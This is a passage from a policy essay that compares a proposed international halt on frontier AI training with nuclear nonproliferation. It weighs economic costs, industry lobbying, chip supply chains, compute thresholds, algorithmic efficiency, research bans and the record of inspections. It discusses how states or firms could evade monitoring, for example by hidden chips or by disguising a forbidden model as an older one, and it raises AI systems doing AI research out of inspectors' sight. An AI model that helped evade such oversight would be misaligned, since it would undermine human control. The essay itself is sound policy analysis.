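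Furman also ran the model in reverse, which gives a rough estimate of the initial economic cost of a halt. If the data centre boom ended and the AI gains in the stock market disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. That is a real loss but far short of a recession, and Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably argue that a halt is well worth it.

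The true cost could be higher. Furman warns that this is only one model, and the simulation leaves out any later productivity gains from AI, which are most of what AI's supporters hope for. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that companies increasingly pay for data centres with leases, private loans and other arrangements that hide some of the debt, so a sudden legal ban might cause losses in unexpected places.

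The losses would also fall unevenly. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Many ordinary savers own shares in them, and the data centres' lenders and landlords would lose money too.

### Opponents at home

Nuclear treaties also had domestic opponents, including generals and weapons laboratories, but none of the treaties threatened companies worth trillions of dollars. Commercial interests did sometimes interfere with nonproliferation. In 1975, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with reactors, despite American objections.

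AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules on election spending. Most of the public fight was between two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Neither network is campaigning for a halt, which would stop both Anthropic's and OpenAI's next models.

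The money achieved little. In the biggest fight, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's network then spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

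*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed election filings a few days before the vote and found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counted $250 million from AI and cryptocurrency groups together, and found that most of their spending on competitive races went to losing candidates. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

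So the industry is less able to buy elections than its wealth suggests, and the public is not on its side. But public support would not be enough to bring about a halt. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of voting senators to approve a treaty, so the companies could block one by winning over about a third of the Senate. They may also have more influence over officials than over voters. Campaign Legal Center thinks the AI industry's earlier spending on President Trump's incoming administration gave it clear influence over policy.

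Votes against data centres don't show support for the halt either. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Many of them might be happy with better AI that ran on computers somewhere else. Still, the movement that stopped nuclear power also began with neighbours objecting to particular plants.

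### Nuclear power, an industry that stalled

Nuclear power is a better test of the objection than nuclear weapons, because it is a useful product that large companies wanted to sell. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000. Its share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has looked for past cases in which people held back a valuable technology because they feared its harms.

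The group's case study of nuclear power, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger, compares four countries.

| Country | What happened | What led to it | Estimated cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Nuclear power came to supply 70% of electricity | The oil crisis of 1973, and a plan that the government adopted without a parliamentary debate | None |
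| United States | Existing plants kept running, but builders started almost no new ones after 1978 | Protests, then safety rules that grew steadily stricter | Up to $16 billion and 20,000 early deaths a year |
| Germany | The last plants closed in 2023 | The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 | About $3.4 billion and 1,100 early deaths a year, from closing half of the plants |
| Italy | All four plants closed by 1990 | The Chernobyl accident and a referendum in 1987 | More than €50 billion in total, according to a later pro-nuclear government |

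The deaths come from air pollution from coal and gas plants, which supplied electricity that reactors could have produced. The American figure is the highest of a range and assumes that a fifth of the country's electricity would have switched from coal to nuclear, and that nuclear power under better rules would have cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. If reactors had replaced natural gas instead, Heninger's method gives about 2,000 deaths a year and hardly any direct savings.

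Even the lower figures show that democracies will accept great harm to avoid a technology that frightens people. But many of the people who caused that harm did not know they were doing so. Nobody asked American voters whether they would accept thousands of deaths a year from coal smoke to avoid a reactor accident.

Heninger blames the American stall mainly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to finish as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger is unsure whether anti-nuclear activists intended this or the commission had no reason to care if plants were built.

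Others put more of the blame on the industry. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER 2026), a free-market think tank, also criticises the regulators, but argues that government subsidies had already encouraged companies to build too many different designs and to make plants too large too quickly. Manufacturers offered early buyers fixed-price guarantees, lost money on them and stopped, which left the owners and their customers with the risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists construction delays and cost overruns alongside worries about safety and waste. If nuclear power had become a bad investment anyway, its history is much weaker evidence that governments can hold back a profitable industry.

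AI Impacts raises a similar doubt about all the cases in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Society would have gained a lot from more reactors, but much of the gain would have been cleaner air, which electricity companies cannot charge for. The companies therefore had less incentive to build reactors than the total benefit suggests. AI companies can charge for nearly everything their models do, so they have a stronger incentive to keep building.

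Another difference is that nuclear power has a substitute, since electricity from a coal plant is the same as electricity from a reactor. When the United States stopped building reactors, customers noticed at most a higher bill. A company counting on a much better AI model would have no equally good substitute.

### Fear of the bomb

Restraint might also have been easier because people associated nuclear power with nuclear war. Heninger thinks this association, together with an exaggerated fear of radioactivity, makes nuclear power seem more dangerous than it is. The worst dam failure killed about 200,000 people, yet dam failures are much less notorious than reactor accidents. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "True, at least for now" to the objection that reactors remind people of destroyed cities, while AI reminds them of harmless tools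 like ChatGPT.

But fear of the bomb cannot explain why countries differed so much. France tested its own nuclear weapons and still built more nuclear power, relative to its size, than almost any other country. Japan is the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, and it had more than 50 reactors before the Fukushima accident. It then shut them all down and has since restarted some. The decisive votes and decisions in Italy and Germany also followed accidents at power stations. Fear of the bomb may have made people quicker to panic, but accidents and local politics seem to have mattered more.

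Regulators also have a reason to be cautious because, as AI Impacts points out, officials are blamed when they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit when they approve something that goes well. An agency that licensed AI training would probably be cautious for the same reason. But nuclear power stalled only in some countries, and AI Impacts warns that the same partial success might not be enough for AI.

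Heninger offers one piece of evidence that local restraint can have wide effects. He argues that stricter American rules seem to have slowed reactor research everywhere, so that countries building new plants still use designs from before 1970. He concludes that stopping innovation is much easier than stopping other countries from copying existing technology. At least for superintelligence, a halt would mean stopping innovation. The American nuclear industry's customers also went on with their lives, and other industries kept growing, without the police state that some critics think a long halt to AI would require.

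### What companies could still sell

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar offer to AI users. They say ChatGPT would not have to go away and people could keep finding new uses for it, which "would still be more change than the world used to see for generations". They favour exceptions for medical AI, provided that it has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". The range of permitted uses would depend on how well inspectors could distinguish them from forbidden development, so better inspection methods would allow more uses. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that people who worry about lost progress should speed it up elsewhere, for example by building more nuclear power plants.

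This offer is worth more than it may seem. If most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, as Carollo and colleagues found, AI companies could earn much more from existing models by finding more customers. A halt might help the market leaders for a while, because nobody could overtake them with a better model and they could stop paying to develop the next one.

It would not satisfy their investors, though. Capital spending by five companies this year is about eight times the $100 billion that the American AI market may earn. Some of that spending is for other things, but the gap is still too large for today's products to justify. Competition would also push down the price of models that could no longer improve much. The medical exception has a problem too, because some of the most useful medical systems might be general ones, and Klyman and Piliero's example of the drug and the neurotoxin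 applies to them.

Yudkowsky and Soares would tell investors what they tell governments, that nobody benefits from a superintelligence that kills everyone. That is true if they are right about the danger, but a company decides only whether to build the next model, which will probably be profitable and probably won't kill anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. A confident chief executive might accept that risk each time, but over ten generations the chance of that happening would be about 40 percent. The owners would profit along the way, and they would share the risk with eight billion people who had not agreed to it.

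They also argue that society is "mostly not clamoring" for each new version of AI. The ballot measures suggest that many Americans would be glad to see the industry slow down. But few people clamour for any product before they have seen it, and use of AI is growing rapidly among consumers and firms. Investors are clamouring for new versions, and they are better organised than the indifferent public.

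A forbidden model trained in secret would be worth much less to a company than an open business with hundreds of millions of customers. The company could not advertise the model, use it to raise money from the public, or explain to customers why its service had suddenly become so good. It could still use the model quietly, for example to trade shares, or pass it off as an older one. Some critics compare AI to illegal drugs, which people sell even in prisons because there is so much money in them, but a drug dealer needs only a supply and some discreet customers.

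Once a halt was in force, the prospect of profit would tempt companies more to seek changes to the rules than to break them. They could ask for a higher training limit or a broader medical exception, and each request might sound reasonable. Something similar is happening with nuclear power. Technology companies want electricity for AI data centres, and the US government is speeding up nuclear development to supply it. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* criticises the way the government is doing this as unsafe. American restraint on new reactors lasted more than four decades and began to weaken when very rich technology companies wanted the power.

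## AI chips compared with uranium and plutonium

Governments could withstand commercial pressure more easily if they controlled an input that every AI developer needs. The nonproliferation system relies on controlling highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and both drafts of the halt would rely on controlling AI chips. Such an input is easy to control if nobody can make the banned product without it, little of it is in circulation, few people can produce it, and inspectors can recognize it when they find it.

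| Condition | Highly enriched uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Indispensable | Yes. No state has built a bomb without one or the other | Yes today, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed |
| Scarce | Yes. Most countries have little or none | No. Companies buy chips by the hundred thousand for lawful work |
| Hard to make | Fairly. Roughly 15 countries have enrichment plants | Very. No country makes the most advanced chips without foreign suppliers |
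| Recognisable | Yes. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a tiny sample | The chips are, but what they are computing is not |

### Who makes the chips

Chips are harder to make than bomb material. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors in them, according to Scher and colleagues. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory used with the processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that each machine weighs 200 tons, is as big as a school bus and sells for hundreds of millions of dollars. They expect that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to reproduce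 the whole supply chain.

Enriching uranium is much easier than making AI chips. Pakistan managed it in the 1980s, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Chips also go out of date or fail within a few years, while uranium-235 and plutonium last for thousands. A government that hid plutonium before signing a treaty would still have it decades later, but hidden chips would gradually become useless.

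On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the short answer to *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* is "By acting soon." According to the site, governments can still turn off the chip supply at its source, but companies are trying to open more chip factories.

Keeping track of chips after they leave the factory is harder. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who argue against the nuclear framework in AI Frontiers, point to reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. Nvidia has also designed slightly weaker chips that it could lawfully sell there, part of what Klyman and Piliero call its repeated circumvention of the controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these weaker chips, using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit in the draft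 treaty.

This evidence somewhat understates how well the halt could work, because the United States imposed its controls against China's wishes and the Chinese government had no reason to help enforce them. Under the halt, China would be a party and have to police its own buyers. Smuggling to a country that had not signed would probably be smaller in scale, since few countries buy as many chips as China. But the smuggling into China shows that customs officers and sellers can't be relied on to stop a product that is small, legal in most places and very profitable.

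China is also building its own supply chain. The draft treaty lists the CloudMatrix 384, made by the Chinese company Huawei, as an example of a chip cluster that would need monitoring. Horowitz and Kahn think the dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary, because export controls give everyone else a reason to develop substitutes. This is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of more than a decade. Ten years is plenty of time to set up a monitoring system, but Scher and colleagues say the halt might have to last for decades, and by then inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as the current ones.

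The larger problem is that chips have so many lawful owners. Scher and colleagues count a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities under IAEA monitoring worldwide. Many universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies could afford half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, so the number of sites holding more than 16 would probably be far higher. Users also do not need to own chips, since cloud companies rent them across borders, which does not happen with plutonium.

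### How clean the nuclear lines are

The IAEA's rule-of-thumb amount for a bomb, called a "significant quantity", is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency counts uranium as highly enriched from 20 percent uranium-235 upward. These thresholds are not exact physical limits. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a skilled designer can use less. The 20 percent line has a stronger physical basis, since a bomb made from uranium below that level would be impractically heavy.

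People who contrast AI with nuclear technology often assume a clear line between nuclear electricity and nuclear weapons. To test this, suppose a country wants 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at weapons grade, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and the standard formula gives about 5,400 units for this amount. The table shows how much of the work is complete at each stage.

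| Stage | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium needed at this stage | Share of the work complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | 6,100 kg | 0% |
| Reactor fuel | 4% | 750 kg | 74% |
| Highly enriched, at the lower limit | 20% | 130 kg | 92% |
| Iran's most enriched stock | 60% | 42 kg | 98% |
| Weapons grade | 90% | 28 kg | 100% |

The calculation assumes that the waste from the natural uranium contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 and that operators feed the richer waste from later stages back into the plant. Different assumptions would change the numbers slightly.

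Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade goes into removing the first few tonnes of uranium-238. Three-quarters of the work is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station, and less than a tenth remains at 20 percent enrichment, the IAEA's threshold for highly enriched uranium. A large power reactor uses around 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which takes about 105,000 separative work units to enrich. An enrichment plant with that capacity could instead produce enough weapons-grade uranium for about 20 bombs a year.

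The line between civilian and military uranium is not very clean either. Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, which no power station needs, while remaining in the NPT. The system is workable because few countries run enrichment plants and everyone else can buy fuel from them. Inspectors can also easily tell 4 percent enrichment from 20 percent by measuring a sample, and the result does not depend on the owner's intentions or the skill of its engineers.

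### Sixteen chips and 10^24 operations

The draft treaty also uses two kinds of line, one for how much hardware someone may hold without inspection and another for how large a training run may be. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the draft uses as its standard. Sixteen of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 a second, and would therefore take

10^22 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7 days,

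to reach the level at which a developer must report a run and accept monitoring. They would take a hundred times as long, about two years, to reach the 10^24 limit. Chips rarely run at full speed in practice, but Scher and colleagues get the same answer by assuming that they run at half speed in an 8-bit format, in which an H100 is twice as fast.

Someone with an uninspected cluster of the largest permitted size, 16 chips, could therefore break the reporting rule within days but would take a very long time to break the ban. The book proposed a stricter limit of eight chips, which would double both times. A footnote to the draft on the book's website acknowledges that 16 is twice what the book described as clearly safe, but says it is probably still safe for some time. Scher and colleagues mention lowering the limit to eight as a possible later revision.

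A determined cheat would use more than 16 chips. About 130 H100s could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in three months, and at $30,000 each they would cost roughly $4 million. That price would be a weak barrier if models of that size were dangerous, but the drafters don't think they are. Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025, and the drafters deliberately set it low to leave room for improvements in algorithms.

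The limit also has to deal with models that already exist. Many companies have published their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall the copies. Both drafts would therefore let people keep using these models but ban training them further above 10^23 FLOP. The nuclear system has no equivalent, because plutonium is a physical material that cannot be downloaded.

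Small losses matter less with chips than with fissile material, at least for now. Someone who steals 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium-235 may have enough for a bomb, but someone who steals 16 H100s could train only a model that would have been unremarkable in 2025. The halt could survive a fair amount of small-scale smuggling as long as a dangerous training run needs thousands of chips.

### Algorithms that need fewer chips

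Both drafts set their limits in operations, but the same number of operations produces a better AI every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and compared it with the computation used to train each model. They estimate that the training computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling about sixfold a year.

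The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold, because it rests on suitable data for only three families of models. The same analysis gave about ninefold when it used the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold.

The draft's ban starts at 100 times its unmonitored level. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, a run that once needed 10^24 FLOP will need only 10^22 after ln(100) / ln(g) years. The last column of the table shows how long efficiency would take to rise by a factor of 10,000, enough to bring a run of 10^26 FLOP down to the unmonitored level.

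| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for 10^24 to fall to 10^22 | Time for 10^26 to fall to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 9 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |

The last column matters because Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, reported this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He said that outsiders had usually overestimated the figure, and that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

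Ho and colleagues find a smaller but still large role for algorithms. They estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better algorithms would have produced about 0.3 points of that, a little over half, with no increase in computation.

The disclosure weakens one of Yudkowsky and Soares's assumptions. They wrote that governments could probably find every relevant data centre as long as training a leading AI took more than 100,000 chips. About 13,000 H100s, each running at 990 trillion operations a second, could perform 10^26 operations in three months, and newer chips are faster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 chips, so a secret project using 13,000 might still be found, but it would be only slightly larger than that.

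The pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news really bad for agreements that rely on verifying computation. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the strongest ones might have taken more. That caution is fair, but a halt that started from these algorithms would still begin with less room than its drafters expected in 2025.

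Fixed legal limits on AI training compute also go out of date, while the IAEA has used the same significant quantities for decades. Anthropic supported a California law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but in June 2026 it began recommending 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the higher figure alone could miss some capable models. The agency head's emergency power to tighten limits is meant to address this problem.

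There is also evidence that a halt would slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help only in very large training runs. Developers who kept scaling up gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while smaller developers' algorithms improved at closer to the pace of hardware. If so, the sixfold figure exaggerates what someone with a few hidden chips could achieve. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers facing a lasting limit on computation might look for algorithms that work better in small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

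Testing new algorithms also takes chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research computation to the power of 0.45. If a halt cut the computation available for this research by 99 percent and left the number of researchers unchanged, progress would fall to 0.01^0.45, or about 13 percent, of its former rate. A sixfold yearly gain would become a 1.25-fold gain, and the hundredfold improvement in the table would take about 20 years instead of 2.6. Such a deep cut is far outside the conditions the model describes, so the result is only a rough guide, but it suggests that controlling chips would give the halt much more time than the table indicates.

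### Banning the research

The drafters did not want to depend on this. Both drafts prohibit research into better training methods, more efficient chips, and ways of training one model across many scattered sites. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. First, steady improvement would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and they do not think governments should monitor those even if they could. Second, some improvements arrive suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Third, somebody might find a different approach to AI that hardly needs special chips.

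To help with enforcement, the November 2025 agreement lists approved techniques. Developers doing medium-sized training runs could use only those, so an unfamiliar method in their code would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

The drafters modelled this ban partly on the American "born secret" rule, but nuclear secrecy did not stop knowledge of how to build a bomb from spreading. Soviet spies obtained it during the Second World War. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in under three years, but could not have built the bomb because they had no plutonium.

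Knowledge is harder to control than uranium or plutonium because it weighs nothing, people can share it without losing it, and others can discover it independently. Each additional bomb requires several more kilograms of material produced in a plant, while one leaked algorithm could help every secret AI project in the world. To the extent that nuclear controls succeeded, they did so by restricting access to the material after the knowledge had spread. Enforcing the halt would also require guarding the knowledge, because every leak would reduce the number of chips needed to cheat.

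Scher and colleagues list other American precedents for restricting information, but the one for encryption is discouraging. Until 1996, the government classified encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Encryption resembles an AI algorithm more closely than a bomb design does, because a person who has the software can use it immediately. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a strong encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet, and the government relaxed its controls a few years later. Another of their precedents, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the government forbid an inventor to publish or even use an invention, but it applies mainly to people who apply for a patent.

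The ban could still work better than this history suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would dissuade almost all potential researchers, since most people do not want to break the law. They think those who continued would lose their funding and their most respectable colleagues. Leading AI research also depends on fairly few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, although tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. They suggest paying researchers to do something else, as the United States and other countries did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

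The companies already have good reasons to keep secrets. When the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Some of the most valuable knowledge is therefore not yet public, and a government that acted soon would not have to get all of it back. But companies keep secrets from rivals because they want to use them, so their secrecy does not mean they would agree to stop.

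A ban aimed at a few thousand people also assumes that people do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much, but that is no longer a safe assumption. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and its engineers shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Inspectors could not interview these systems about their loyalties as they might interview a physicist. They would have to check what the chips in permitted data centres were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new model.

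This also makes the chip limits more important. An AI that does research needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. If inspectors could monitor both uses, a secret project would have to rely mostly on human thinking and small experiments, and Tadepalli's model suggests that its research would be slow.

### Horowitz and Kahn's objection

Horowitz and Kahn think the nuclear framework is wrong for AI even as a starting point. They argue that nuclear technology's most important application in world politics is the bomb and that it supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, while AI is useful throughout the economy and anyone can download many advanced models. They accept that AI might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, but point out that a larger supply of physics graduates might too, and governments do not regulate advanced degrees like weapons.

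Horowitz and Kahn's second argument concerns excludability, the ability to keep others from getting something. They call nonproliferation essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them, as with uranium and plutonium. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but a poor one because of smuggling, Chinese competition and better algorithms. Chips may not even be the long-term limit on AI progress, they add, since the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has worried that adding more computation may stop producing breakthroughs. They also think that if cheap open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, states will have little reason to stockpile the controlled chips, and a cartel will have little to withhold.

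The first two arguments are strong against a treaty to stop the spread of AI in general, but weaker against the halt, which would leave existing models in use. If most governments are satisfied with open models, that helps the halt, because fewer of them would want enough chips to train something dangerous. The second argument is also overstated. A supply chain is excludable for as long as it has only one maker of a crucial machine, and even temporary control would be worth a lot to people who think the alternative is extinction.

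Horowitz and Kahn's third argument is that a bomb's value is all-or-nothing, while the value of AI rises gradually, as they say electricity's does. They concede that a breakthrough in superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, but they answer that superintelligence is an ambiguous and unproven idea and that AI has strategic value well before that point.

For Yudkowsky and Soares, the concession covers the only case that matters. They define superintelligence as a threshold, with everyone alive on one side and dead on the other, so in this respect it is more like the bomb than like electricity. But the comparison fails elsewhere, because nobody can calculate how many operations a superintelligence needs. Physicists can calculate how much uranium a bomb needs, so inspectors can keep a state below that amount while letting it run power stations. The drafters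 therefore set their limit on AI far below anything they think dangerous, which forbids a lot of AI that is probably harmless. Horowitz and Kahn say the value of this AI rises by degrees.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather improve the bodies that already regulate particular uses, and they suggest models such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Agencies like these could regulate medical software or aircraft well, but they would not stop a company from training a superintelligence in a data centre, because they regulate products and services that people intend to use. This gap doesn't matter to someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible, but for someone who takes the threshold seriously, an imperfect control on chips is better than good controls on everything else.

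## Detecting a violation

Limits on chips and training runs will deter cheating only if potential cheats expect to be found out. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience checking on secretive governments, and uranium and plutonium leave evidence that computing does not. But inspectors have missed a great deal, for reasons that matter for AI.

### What there is to see

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how governments check on each other's nuclear work. Test explosions are the easiest activity to detect. A worldwide network of 300 sensors picks up the shock waves and radioactive particles they release, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Earlier stages of weapons work also leave traces. Inspectors who sampled three suspected sites in Iran found man-made uranium particles at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain.

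At declared plants, inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers, in case somebody has emptied a few, and precise measurements of a random sample, in case somebody has taken a little from each. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. It inspects every month, every three months or every year, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. As far as Baker knows, no state has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under these inspections.

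A large data centre is also hard to hide. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs as much as a small city. Satellites can spot the transmission lines, cooling equipment and big, warm building. Chip makers' sales records provide separate evidence. A site inside a mountain would still need power, and they estimate that running 200,000 chips on diesel generators would take about 20 tanker lorries of fuel a day.

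None of this shows what the chips are doing. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions with an old model. Measurements inside the building, such as the traffic between chips, may help inspectors tell the two apart, but a cheating government would have every reason to make that harder. Inspectors who came once a year could also arrive after a training run had finished, since a run may take only a few months.

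Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the tools that a halt might need by how ready they were. They saw no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or watching for new chip factories. They gave the lowest grade, meaning that no working prototype existed, to software that monitors what chips compute and to monitoring devices built into the chips, but rated some cruder controls as ready, such as limiting the connections between chips to make it harder to train a large model. In 2025, inspectors could therefore have counted chips much more reliably than they could have checked what the chips were computing.

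### The programme that inspectors missed

Iraq was a member of the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections, but in the 1980s it ran a secret bomb programme alongside its declared activities. Some of the work took place in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The agency discovered how far the programme had advanced only after the United States and its allies defeated Iraq in 1991. That April, a Security Council resolution asked the agency to verify that Iraq dismantled the programme (Mayhew 2023).

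The inspectors had mostly done what the rules asked of them. The standard NPT inspection agreement covered declared material and gave them very limited means of looking for anything else. According to Baker, experts think the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants. The negotiators also doubted that most countries could make bomb material entirely on their own, and thought no government would accept searches all over its territory. Inspections under this agreement also missed secret nuclear work in Iran, Libya, Syria, Yugoslavia and South Korea. Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, compared Iraq's significance for safeguards to Chernobyl's for safety.

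After 1991 the agency started using powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples, and in 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol. States that accept the protocol must report on their uranium mines, their centrifuge factories and the other buildings on their nuclear sites, and inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also ask to take samples anywhere in the country, although a state may say it cannot provide access and offer another way to settle the question.

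Nobody knows how well these stronger rules would work against a state determined to cheat, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying them. The IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. For 2021, it had not finished assessing whether there was secret nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both the standard agreement and the protocol.

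Kelley (2023), a former inspector who worked in Iraq, Libya and South Africa, points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the IAEA has long had the right to demand special inspections but has used it only in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. The agency is reluctant because a demand could start a major crisis with the state concerned, and Kelley thinks it has forfeited the right by not using it. The challenge inspections in the draft treaty could easily go unused too, particularly if the suspected state were the United States or China.

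### The search for a programme that was gone

In the 1990s, inspectors in Iraq had the opposite problem. The Security Council had given them sweeping powers, but they were looking for weapons programmes that Iraq had largely ended. Kelley writes that the nuclear programme was gone by the early 1990s. Coe and Vaynman say in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that Iraq had suspended all its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once other countries lifted their sanctions.

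Iraq nevertheless kept obstructing the inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to his Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so inspectors could hardly investigate it without learning how to get past his guards. He had good reason to worry, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials mostly took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

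Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this threat to Saddam Hussein's security, Iraq would have accepted the inspections, the United States would have been reassured, and there would have been no war in 2003. The last step is doubtful. According to Kelley, Iraq was cooperating extensively by 2003, and the IAEA was able to document thoroughly that it had no nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that American intelligence agencies had presumed Iraq was still pursuing the weapons, and attributed the lack of direct evidence to Iraq's skill at hiding things. If Washington or Beijing came to think this way about the other's AI programme, a clean inspection would not reassure them.

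### How much inspection a state can stand

Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model to explain why arms control agreements are so rare. A simplified version shows how good inspectors have to be. Suppose that a state cheats and has a chance λ of succeeding each month. Success is worth G to it, compared with being punished, and the benefits of the agreement are worth S. It loses S if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability τ each month, or if it succeeds, because everyone then finds out. Leaving out the cost of cheating and any discounting of the future, it will comply if

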